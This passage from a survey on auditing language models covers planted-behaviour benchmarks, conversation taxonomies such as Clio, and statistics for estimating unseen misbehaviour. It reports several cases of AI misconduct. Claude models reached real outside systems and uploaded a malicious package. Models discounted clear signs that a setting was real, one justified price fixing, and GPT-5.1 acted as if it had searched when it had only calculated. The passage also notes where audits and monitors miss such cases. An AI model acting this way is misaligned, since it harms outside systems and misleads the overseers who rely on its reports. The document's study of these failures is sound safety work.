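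AuditBench can't measure how often that happens, because somebody had already thought of all 14 of its behaviours. If real models had 30 kinds of flaw, including these 14, an agent could score 100% on the benchmark and still find fewer than half of them. A benchmark of planted behaviours also can't show whether the true number is 30 or 3,000.

An agent in AuditBench also does not have to determine whether there is anything to find, because every target has a planted behaviour and the agent is told to identify it. It gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, whereas in a real audit someone would have to investigate all ten. Some guesses scored as wrong may describe real behaviours, because Llama has quirks of its own that the researchers did not remove.

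Extra runs help only if the agent sometimes finds the behaviour, and they add to the guesses the auditor must check. Using chat alone, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs on the target that was sceptical of AI regulation. If that is the true rate, the auditor would need about 47 runs for a 95% chance of finding the behaviour at least once, and would then have 470 guesses to check.

These are good reasons not to treat a hit rate as a measure of coverage, but repeated blind tests are still the best calibration available. An auditor's report gives little indication of how much the auditor missed, and only a test with a known answer can measure that. Without such tests, researchers might have assumed that steering a target towards honesty makes it easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that agents are more useful than human teams here because tests with agents can be repeated. They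 also developed their tools on only six of the 14 behaviours, so that the other eight would be a fairer test.

Failures in these tests are more informative about real audits than successes are. An agent that misses a planted behaviour when it knows one exists will probably also miss a subtler one that nobody suspects. But a success might depend on the artificial way researchers planted the behaviour. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by planting new behaviours in new ways, preferably without telling the people who design the auditing tools, but the tests will still contain only behaviours that somebody thought of.

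### Audits of the newest models

AI companies now use automated audits to assess their own models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes adversarial auditing as one of three approaches, along with fixed tests for known risks and monitoring of the model during training and use. OpenAI says each approach has shortcomings.

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, includes an automated behavioural audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists the card's other tests, which cover reward hacking, honesty, self-serving bias, escapes from closed test environments, and whether the model tries to protect its goals from further training. One part of the audit measures whether the model would publish harmful content in public package registries,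 where programmers download shared code.

An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had already done something like this outside any audit. During a cybersecurity test, it uploaded a malicious package to a public registry. This was one of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The new part of the audit was probably a response to this, so the list of topics seems to grow at least partly because of incidents that earlier audits had not prevented.

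The incidents were hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed Claude might have had internet access. The search led to three incidents but missed another set of transcripts of tests with internet access. Staff noticed that set, which contained the fourth incident, only while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

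Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. The known incidents tested the search much as planted behaviours do, but there were only four. A search with only a 47% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about one time in 20. The much wider coverage is more reassuring than this result, because the first search had failed by overlooking a set of transcripts.

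In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a detailed argument for a low rating. It distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that depends on context. The company considers unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because of its alignment assessment. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues only that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The limitations listed in the report include the possibility that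 some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected.

In AuditBench, the agent using only chat reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion, but rarely found the target model that treats Anthropic's researchers differently from everyone else.

METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

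Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

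Limited capability becomes a weaker reason as models improve. In November, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for Mythos 5.2, but reported METR's estimate that AI research inside Anthropic was moving about 1.9 times as fast as before.

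## Taxonomies of behaviour built from conversations and test scenarios

An automated audit can't be more complete than the list of topics it starts from. Researchers have made such lists top-down, by having a person or a language model write categories and then tests for each one, and bottom-up, by collecting real conversations, grouping similar ones and naming the groups. Either kind of list could stand in for the classes of an image classifier if it included the behaviours that matter.

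### A grid that recorded its own gaps

In 2022, developers tested their language models on datasets they chose themselves, which made the results hard to compare. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a common grid called HELM. Its rows are scenarios, each combining a task, a kind of text and a language, such as answering questions about news articles in English. Its columns are metrics, such as accuracy, fairness and toxicity. The grid has 16 core scenarios and seven metrics, and the researchers measured 98 of its 112 cells (87.5%). They added 26 scenarios for specific skills and risks, including disinformation.

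They ran 30 models on this grid. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised that to 96%. But the researchers wrote the list of core scenarios themselves. They acknowledge that nobody can consider every scenario or quality that might matter, and they argue that an evaluation should therefore state what it leaves out. Because they described the wider range of possible tests before choosing among them, they could name several gaps, including languages other than English, neglected English dialects and measures of trustworthiness.

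This is more informative than a collection of datasets with no stated plan. But it reveals only gaps that somebody can already describe, because the grid has no cell for a category nobody has thought of.

Developers can also train on a fixed public list. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models deliberately trained for the study on the test questions of HELM-lite, a ten-scenario version of HELM that takes less computation than the full 42. A model trained this way could do well on every listed scenario without being any better at the unlisted ones.

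### Having a model propose the tests

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had a language model write the categories. One model, the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject, and the same model can play both parts. Each round has four steps:

1. The scientist reads a random selection of the tasks in the archive, which at first contains only trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
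2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes a program to set them and score the answers.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The archive records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which fell into 25 clusters. GPT-4o failed some surprisingly simple tasks. Asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but did not replace "dog". People judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human ones (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), although they were slightly too high and agreement was lower on the hardest tasks.

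The list was far from finished after 5,000 rounds. Over the whole run, about 27% of proposals (1,330 of 5,000) were new, and the rate was still around 20% at the end. At that rate, another 5,000 rounds would add about 1,000 tasks.

The list also depends on the scientist. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still the subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters. Many of the tasks were more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Sonnet may have proposed more varied tasks, or it may have judged tasks to be new more readily, since the scientist makes that judgement too. Repeated runs with one scientist gave consistent collections, but these can still omit much of what a different scientist would find. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists.

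The tasks were all single text exchanges, so a list made this way would miss behaviours that develop over a conversation, as sycophancy often does.

### Clio: grouping real conversations

Users ask for things that neither a researcher nor a scientist model would think of testing. A company with millions of users has a record of those requests, but reading them would take too long and would invade people's privacy. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to summarise them. It works as follows:

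1. **Summaries.** Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other private details. The question is usually what the user wanted.
2. **Embeddings.** Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. **Clusters.** The k-means algorithm divides the summaries into $k$ groups, where the analyst chooses $k$. Clio then drops any group with too few conversations or too few user accounts.
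4. **Names.** Claude reads 50 summaries from each group and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, and writes a name and description that distinguish the two. A further check removes groups whose descriptions reveal private information.
5. **Hierarchy.** Claude proposes broader categories, assigns each group to one of them, and repeats this until only a few categories remain at the top.

For example, one user in a public collection of chats pasted in a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' complaints against England. Clio grouped the conversation with multiple-choice questions on history and politics. That group was part of a category for multiple-choice questions in general, which was itself part of a category for academic and educational work.

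Clio found thousands of groups in a million conversations from October 2024. Such groups can reveal patterns that no single conversation would show. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff used the group to find a network of automated accounts producing spam.

Tamkin and colleagues checked the summaries and names by hand, and tested the whole system on conversations that Claude had written about known topics.

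| Check | Ordinary conversations | Potentially harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summary is accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Group name is accurate | 99% | 96% |
| Invented conversation ends up under the right topic | 94% | 84% |

The last row comes from invented conversations, about 19,500 on 20 ordinary topics and about as many on 18 harmful ones. Guessing would have been right about 5% of the time. The researchers gave Clio the correct list of topics, and it only had to assign its groups to them, so the figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations, not whether it would find the right categories unaided. When it made its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that combined explaining complex topics with fixing technology problems. Each invented topic had about 1,000 conversations on average, so the test provides little evidence about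 rare topics.

### How a minimum size removes rare behaviours

Clio drops small groups because a description of a few people's conversations could identify them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. If a sample has $N$ conversations and the minimum is $m$, a behaviour can be expected to form a large enough group only if its frequency $f$ satisfies

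$$f \ge \frac{m}{N} = \frac{50}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear about ten times in this sample, and Clio would discard it even if it had grouped all ten correctly. A larger sample would reveal rarer behaviours, but the minimum number of accounts, which protects unusual users, would still remove any behaviour that only one or two people had provoked.

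Anthropic turns this rule off for safety investigations, whose results only a few authorised staff can see. Turning it off helps with small groups but not with behaviours too rare to form a group. K-means assigns every conversation to the nearest group, so ten odd conversations might end up among 990 ordinary ones. A random sample of 50 summaries from that group would include at least one odd conversation only about 40% of the time, and even then Claude would probably name the group after the ordinary ones.

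Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but serious behaviour and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. They also keep their values of $k$ secret, because someone could use them to work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

### A list of values

Clio's groups usually describe what users ask for, so they form a list of situations. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used the same system in *Values in the Wild* to list the values that Claude's replies express. They define a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that seems to influence a reply. For instance, if a user complains that their job doesn't match their role and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the reply expresses "personal agency".

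"Values in the Wild" started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values in each conversation, in at most four words per value, and found 3,307 different values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, but three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04%.

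To organise the values, the researchers asked for a hierarchy with four levels and five categories at the top. Clio's method aims to shrink the list by the same factor at each step. With $L$ levels, the target sizes follow

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)} = \left(\frac{5}{3{,}307}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.115$$

which gives about 380 groups at the second level and 44 at the third. Claude may depart from each target by up to half, and it produced 266 and 26. The five top categories are practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal values. The researchers then reviewed every group and rewrote names that were unclear or wrong. The number five therefore reflects what they asked for, while the contents of the categories came from the conversations.

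The list included values that Anthropic would not want, such as "dominance" and "amorality". Most occurred about 0.01% of the time. They were concentrated in certain tasks, and the researchers reported them to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, in which a user gets round a model's safeguards. A list based only on the values that Anthropic trains for would have left them out. But the study also used minimum group sizes, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge excludes rare interactions. The method also can't be used before a model's release, because it needs conversations with real users.

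### Are the categories found or imposed?

If the categories were already in the data, different people should arrive at much the same list. Huang and colleagues report that their labels matched human judgement in 98.8% of 80 conversations, but the reviewers saw Claude's labels before deciding whether these covered the values they would have named themselves. That is a much easier test than having two people label the same conversation independently, which the study did not do.

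Some of the disagreements it found were about what should count as one of Claude's values. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, the text expresses religious devotion, but that value may not be Claude's. Reviewers would need a rule for separating Claude's values from those it expresses on request, because more careful reading alone wouldn't settle the question.

The level of detail is also a choice. The list has separate entries for personal autonomy, team autonomy, patient autonomy and learner autonomy. An auditor could count them as one value or four, which would change any estimate of coverage.

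Tamkin and colleagues describe types of conversation as a continuum without clear gaps. K-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, whether or not the data has natural divisions. Gordon and colleagues at least didn't have to choose a number in advance when they clustered a model's internal signatures. Clio's groups also depend on whether its first step asks Claude to summarise each conversation's topic or the user's style of prompting.

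An auditor can still use imposed categories to track whether a behaviour is becoming more common, since this only requires applying the same definition each time. An exhaustive audit depends much more on where the category boundaries lie, because a category can pass inspection while containing a harmful behaviour that resembles the harmless ones grouped with it.

### Agents with a fixed job

Some language models have a job narrow enough that someone can list the model's behaviours in advance. An airline's customer service agent, for example, can book, change and cancel flights, using a fixed set of tools and following a written policy. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied four such agents from a public benchmark and used the policy documents to list what each agent should be able to do, with 145 items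 in total.

Their testing system, AgentEval, never sees the inventory or the agent's code. It talks to the agent in 12 to 16 practice sessions, works out what the agent does, and writes up to 50 tests of ordinary tasks. A separate language model, which the researchers call the auditor, has access to the source code and the inventory and decides which items the valid tests cover. If $I$ is the inventory and $C$ the items covered, then

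$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|I|}$$

| Agent | Items in inventory | Average coverage | Items missed, on average | Distinct boundaries tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 39 | 95% | 2 | 46.0 |
| Retail | 31 | 95% | 2 | 42.6 |
| Telecom | 30 | 87% | 4 | 38.8 |
| Banking | 45 | 72% | 13 | 42.4 |

These figures depend on the auditor's judgement. To choose an auditor, Lin and colleagues asked several language models which items 26 of the airline tests covered, and compared each model's list with a human expert's. For the model they chose, 94% of the items on either list were on both, and both lists put coverage at 82%. The agreement is close, but it involves one expert and one agent, and the researchers used the same comparison to select the model. Agreement could be lower for banking, where the rules are more complicated.

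The last column of the table has no percentages because nobody had a list of boundaries. A boundary is a point where the agent must check something before continuing, such as whether the customer has confirmed a cancellation. AgentEval wrote up to 50 boundary tests per agent, and the auditor counted how many different boundaries they covered. The count can't exceed 50, may include similar boundaries as separate ones, and doesn't show how many boundaries the tests missed.

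Some of the worst faults appeared at boundaries. When a customer asked to cancel an $8,872 booking, the airline agent did so immediately without asking for confirmation, so the customer's change of mind in the next message came too late. The retail agent refused to show a customer someone else's order but revealed the owner's user ID, city, state and ZIP code. An inventory of what an agent should do would have no entry for a leak like this. Although the agent's job is narrow, a general language model writes its replies, which can contain things the policy doesn't cover.

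Covering an item also doesn't guarantee finding its faults. Lin and colleagues planted faults in the agents and ran the relevant tests. On average, the tests caught 28 of 32 faults in the agents' instructions but 17 of 29 in their tools. For the retail agent, they caught an average of 3.4 of 8 tool faults, despite 95% coverage. One reason is that the agent often worked out the correct value from the conversation or passed the customer to a human, so the fault didn't show in its replies.

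### Categories added after an incident

Developers of general-purpose models have no policy document that lists everything the model might do, and they learn of some gaps only when something goes wrong. In its September assessment of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic says that its pre-release audits gave no indication of misalignment this severe. The missing test, it says, was a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted targets.

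Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Earlier system cards had already described milder forms of both. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had justified fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical. A checklist would therefore have shown both behaviours as examined, even though Anthropic hadn't tested them in the situation where they became dangerous.

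The company also changed how it classified the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, treated three of them as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September, the company had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' activations. It concluded that the models had discounted clear signs that the systems were real, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

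A taxonomy built from summaries of transcripts could repeat that early mistake, because the model that writes the summaries reads the same reasoning. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the claim that the setting was simulated.

Anthropic has since added tests for these situations, including an exercise that can be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. They acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the setting was a simulation, so the company is cautious about what the results imply for real systems. It also thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

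## Measuring coverage when the possible outputs cannot be listed

Ecologists often want to know how many species they have failed to catch, without a full list of species to check against. In the 1950s, statisticians found that the species caught only once provide much of the information needed to estimate this. Researchers now apply the same idea to language models, counting kinds of output instead of species.

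### Three choices behind a coverage figure

An auditor who reports 97% coverage has made three choices: what counts as one kind of behaviour, which inputs to sample from, and whether to weight rare kinds of behaviour by how often they occur or how much harm they do. Changing any of these choices can change the figure even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a model invents a court case in one transcript and a clinical trial in another. Someone who treats legal and medical inventions as two kinds, each seen once, has more reason to expect further new kinds than someone who treats all invented sources as one kind, seen twice.

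A rate applies only to the mix of inputs that produced it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, try to reproduce the mix that a new OpenAI model will receive. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They think this largely reduces the problem of coverage to drawing enough samples and auditing them well enough to notice what they contain.

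Even this sample leaves a lot out, including business customers, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Older inputs also gave worse estimates of how often known kinds of misbehaviour would occur. Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. Conventional tests resemble real use even less, and a model that can distinguish the two may behave differently when tested. A detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from such tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

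An audit's coverage can be high when measured by frequency but low when measured by harm. Suppose a model misformats a table in one reply in 100 and deletes a user's files in one in a million. An audit that found only the formatting fault would cover 99.99% of the faulty replies. If deleting files is a million times as harmful as misformatting a table, the same audit would cover about 1% of the expected harm.

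### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose an auditor has sorted $N$ transcripts into kinds, and $n_1$ of the kinds occur only once. If the auditor set one transcript aside at random, its kind would be absent from the rest only if it was one of those $n_1$. A fraction $n_1/N$ of the transcripts are therefore unlike all the others, and the next transcript should be new about as often:

$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

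The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of transcripts. If 300 kinds appear once in 10,000 transcripts, the estimate is 3%, so about three of the next 100 transcripts should belong to a kind that the auditor hasn't seen.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate an earlier guarantee on the estimate's accuracy. If the samples are independent and come from the same source, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ the error is no more than

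$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

For 10,000 transcripts and 95% confidence ($\gamma = 0.05$), this comes to about 5.1 percentage points, so the true missing mass could be anywhere from zero to 8.1%. The guarantee holds for every possible distribution of kinds, so the actual error will usually be smaller. But an auditor would need about 257,000 transcripts to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point, and about 26 million to guarantee a tenth of a point.

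Now suppose the auditor sorts the same 10,000 transcripts into broader kinds, and only two of those kinds appear exactly once. The estimate falls from 3% to 0.02%, although the auditor has learned nothing new about the model. Both estimates can be correct. Nearly all new transcripts may fit a broad kind already seen, such as "gives false information", while about 3% of them show a narrower kind that nobody has seen. An auditor can therefore get a more reassuring figure by merging categories. Clio-style categories leave out any group below a minimum size, so no kind occurs only once and the estimate is always zero.

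In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) apply missing mass to the narrower problem of covering the possible answers to one question. They sample several answers from a model and estimate the missing mass, which here is the probability that the correct answer is not among them. If it is too high, they add a label called "everything else" to the list of candidate answers. The label makes the list complete but gives the user no information, so they try to use it as rarely as possible. They keep sampling answers as long as each new one reduces the missing mass enough to be worthwhile.

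### Requiring more than one example

One example may not be enough to judge how a model handles a kind of input. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore measure the probability that the next input belongs to a kind with fewer than $\tau$ examples:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of kind $x$, and $N_n(x)$ is how many of the $n$ samples belong to it. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary missing mass. A second version multiplies each term by a weight for harm, which deals with the problem of the deleted files. But someone has to set the weights, which is impossible for kinds of output that nobody has thought of.

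Pal and colleagues tested the measure on wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not on language models. In one set of sensor data, they found 14 kinds when sorting by activity alone, 44 after adding sensor tilt, and 78 after also adding movement intensity. Blind-spot mass rose as the kinds became finer. With still finer kinds, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. They got a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

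This agreement is weak evidence for Pal and colleagues' claim that the method works across fields, because dividing a small sample finely enough can push the figure towards 100%. They also calculated the probabilities from observed frequencies, so kinds that never appeared have a probability of zero. The measure is more useful for comparing audits that use the same categories.

### How many kinds are left

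The same missing mass can come from very different numbers of unseen kinds. A missing mass of 3% could consist of 300 kinds that each occur once in 10,000 transcripts, or 30,000 kinds that each occur once in a million. An auditor could hope to find most of the 300 with a few times as many transcripts, but finding most of the 30,000 would take millions.

To estimate the number, an auditor also needs $n_2$, the number of kinds seen exactly twice. A method that ecologists use for counting animals, capture–recapture, gives

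$$\hat K = S + \frac{n_1(n_1 - 1)}{2(n_2 + 1)}$$

where $S$ is the number of kinds seen so far and $\hat K$ is the estimated total. With 300 kinds seen once and 99 seen twice, about 450 kinds remain unseen. With only nine seen twice, the figure is about 4,500, although the estimated missing mass is 3% in both cases. The formula tends to give too low a total, because a very rare kind is likely to leave no trace in the sample.

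Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use this formula to estimate how many useful instructions they have yet to find for a prompt. An instruction, such as one telling the model to avoid filler words, counts only if it repeatedly improves the model's performance. The researchers collect instructions by searching online, asking a language model and extracting them from prompts that another program has optimised.

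Spangher and colleagues assume that the pieces are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they appear carries no information. They acknowledge that the draws are not fully independent, because each source supplies its pieces in one batch. This could easily make the estimated total too high, because a language model that writes a list of suggestions usually avoids repeating itself, so more pieces occur only once. They also match pieces by shared words, so two instructions that mean the same thing in different words could count as separate discoveries, which would again raise the total.

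Automated audits have the same problem more severely. In the capability discovery runs of Lu and colleagues, the scientist model read earlier tasks and was instructed to propose something new. The number of tasks that appear only once depends heavily on those instructions, so the formulas above don't apply. Accordingly, Spangher and colleagues claim only to estimate what their chosen sources have yet to supply, which excludes anything that no source could find.

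### What a model knows but hasn't said

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimate how many more items a model would name if someone kept asking. Their method, KnowSum, works as follows for mathematical theorems:

1. They ask the model 30,000 times to name 20 theorems.
2. They check each name against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, and discard any they can't find.
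3. They merge names that lead to the same page, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
4. They count how many theorems appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. They use these counts to predict how many new theorems would appear in $t$ times as many further answers.

The prediction is

$$\hat N_{\text{unseen}}(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} h_s n_s, \qquad h_s = -(-t)^s\, P\!\left(\mathrm{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \ge s\right)$$

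where $n_s$ is the number of theorems seen exactly $s$ times, and $k$ is how many of these counts the researchers use. $\mathrm{Bin}$ is the number of successes in $k$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/(t+1)$. The probability reduces the weights, which would otherwise grow as powers of $t$. The researchers set $t = 100$ for their main results. With $k = 8$, a theorem seen once then adds about 8 to the estimate, one seen twice subtracts about 26, and one seen three times adds about 52. Small changes in the counts can therefore have a large effect.

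| Model | List | Items seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Theorems | 702 | 1,189 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Theorems | 868 | 1,064 |
| Llama 3 70B | Theorems | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3 70B | All human diseases | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Mistral 7B | Anatomical diseases only | 489 | 1,723 |
| Mistral 7B | All human diseases | 859 | 1,276 |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o had the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their knowledge. The share varied widely between tasks, however, and on the theorem list seven of the nine models named at least 59% of their estimated total.

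The last two rows of the table can't both be right. Anatomical diseases, which affect a particular part of the body, are a subset of human diseases, but the method estimates that Mistral's knowledge includes more anatomical diseases than human diseases altogether. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 contain a similar contradiction, with 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts, a category that includes theorems.

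The long extrapolation is a likely cause. When the researchers tested the method by hiding part of the data, the estimates closely matched the true number of unseen theorems, but they extrapolated to at most three times as many answers as they had used, compared with 100 times as many in their main results. The totals also changed with the prompt and with how randomly the model chose its words.

KnowSum works under better conditions than would be available in most audits. Theorems have names, and reference sites can be used to check whether a theorem is real and whether two names refer to the same one. Li and colleagues point out that even proof techniques would be much harder to count, because a program can't easily tell which ones a proof uses. Ways of misleading a user would presumably be at least as hard to count.

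### What a clean sample rules out

Auditors often care most about a behaviour that hasn't appeared in the sample at all. If it occurs at rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ independent samples is $(1-p)^N$. To find the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

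After 10,000 clean samples, the auditor can say that the rate is probably below 0.03%. Over a billion queries, that still allows up to 300,000 events. To lower the limit to one event per billion queries, the auditor would need about three billion clean samples.

This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour every time. If the auditor recognises only half of the cases, the limit doubles to $6/N$. Hit rates on planted behaviours can give a rough estimate of this correction, but only for behaviours similar to the planted ones.

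Williams and colleagues made a similar calculation for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had named in advance. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A kind escapes with probability at most $0.05/10$ if its rate $\theta$ satisfies

$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(N, \theta) < 10\big) \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

For about 700,000 samples, the smallest such rate is 0.00286%, or roughly one reply in 35,000. A kind at this rate would appear about 20 times on average. An auditor who knew to look for a single named behaviour, and found no instances of it, could set a limit almost seven times lower, at about 0.0004%.

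The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic after the release of GPT-5.4. This supports the claim that there were none above the limit only if the audit finds everything that appears ten times. The evidence that it does is one earlier case, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers showed afterwards that their audit would have caught this before release, but they acknowledge that the behaviour was relatively common. Even a rate just below the limit would mean about 28,000 events in a billion replies.

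### Forecasting the worst query

Auditors can learn more from each query by running it many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests.

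Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$. They estimate this for a small set of test queries and use the highest values to predict the worst query in a much larger set. They begin by converting each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the share of queries $S(\psi)$ that score above $\psi$ often follows a simple rule:

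$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. In a deployment with $n$ queries, the worst one should be roughly the one that only a share $1/n$ of queries would exceed. Setting $S(\psi) = 1/n$ gives its predicted score $Q(n)$, which they convert back to a probability:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_{\text{worst}} = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$$

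Under this rule, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p_{\text{worst}}$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in a million replies, and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. The factor is then two-thirds, so the worst of 10,000 queries should produce the behaviour in about 0.2% of replies, and the worst of 100,000 in about 1.7%.

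Many weak queries can matter as much as one strong one. If each of $n$ queries gets one reply, the chance of at least one event is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

With 10,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, this is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that accurate. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

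Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance, because this takes little compute, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled replies and searched them for a keyword, and the forecasts remained accurate. But the fit depends on only ten scores, so a different set of test queries can give a noticeably different forecast. The researchers checked predictions for deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test set. Forecasting a billion real queries from 1,000 test queries would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

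### Importance sampling for one query

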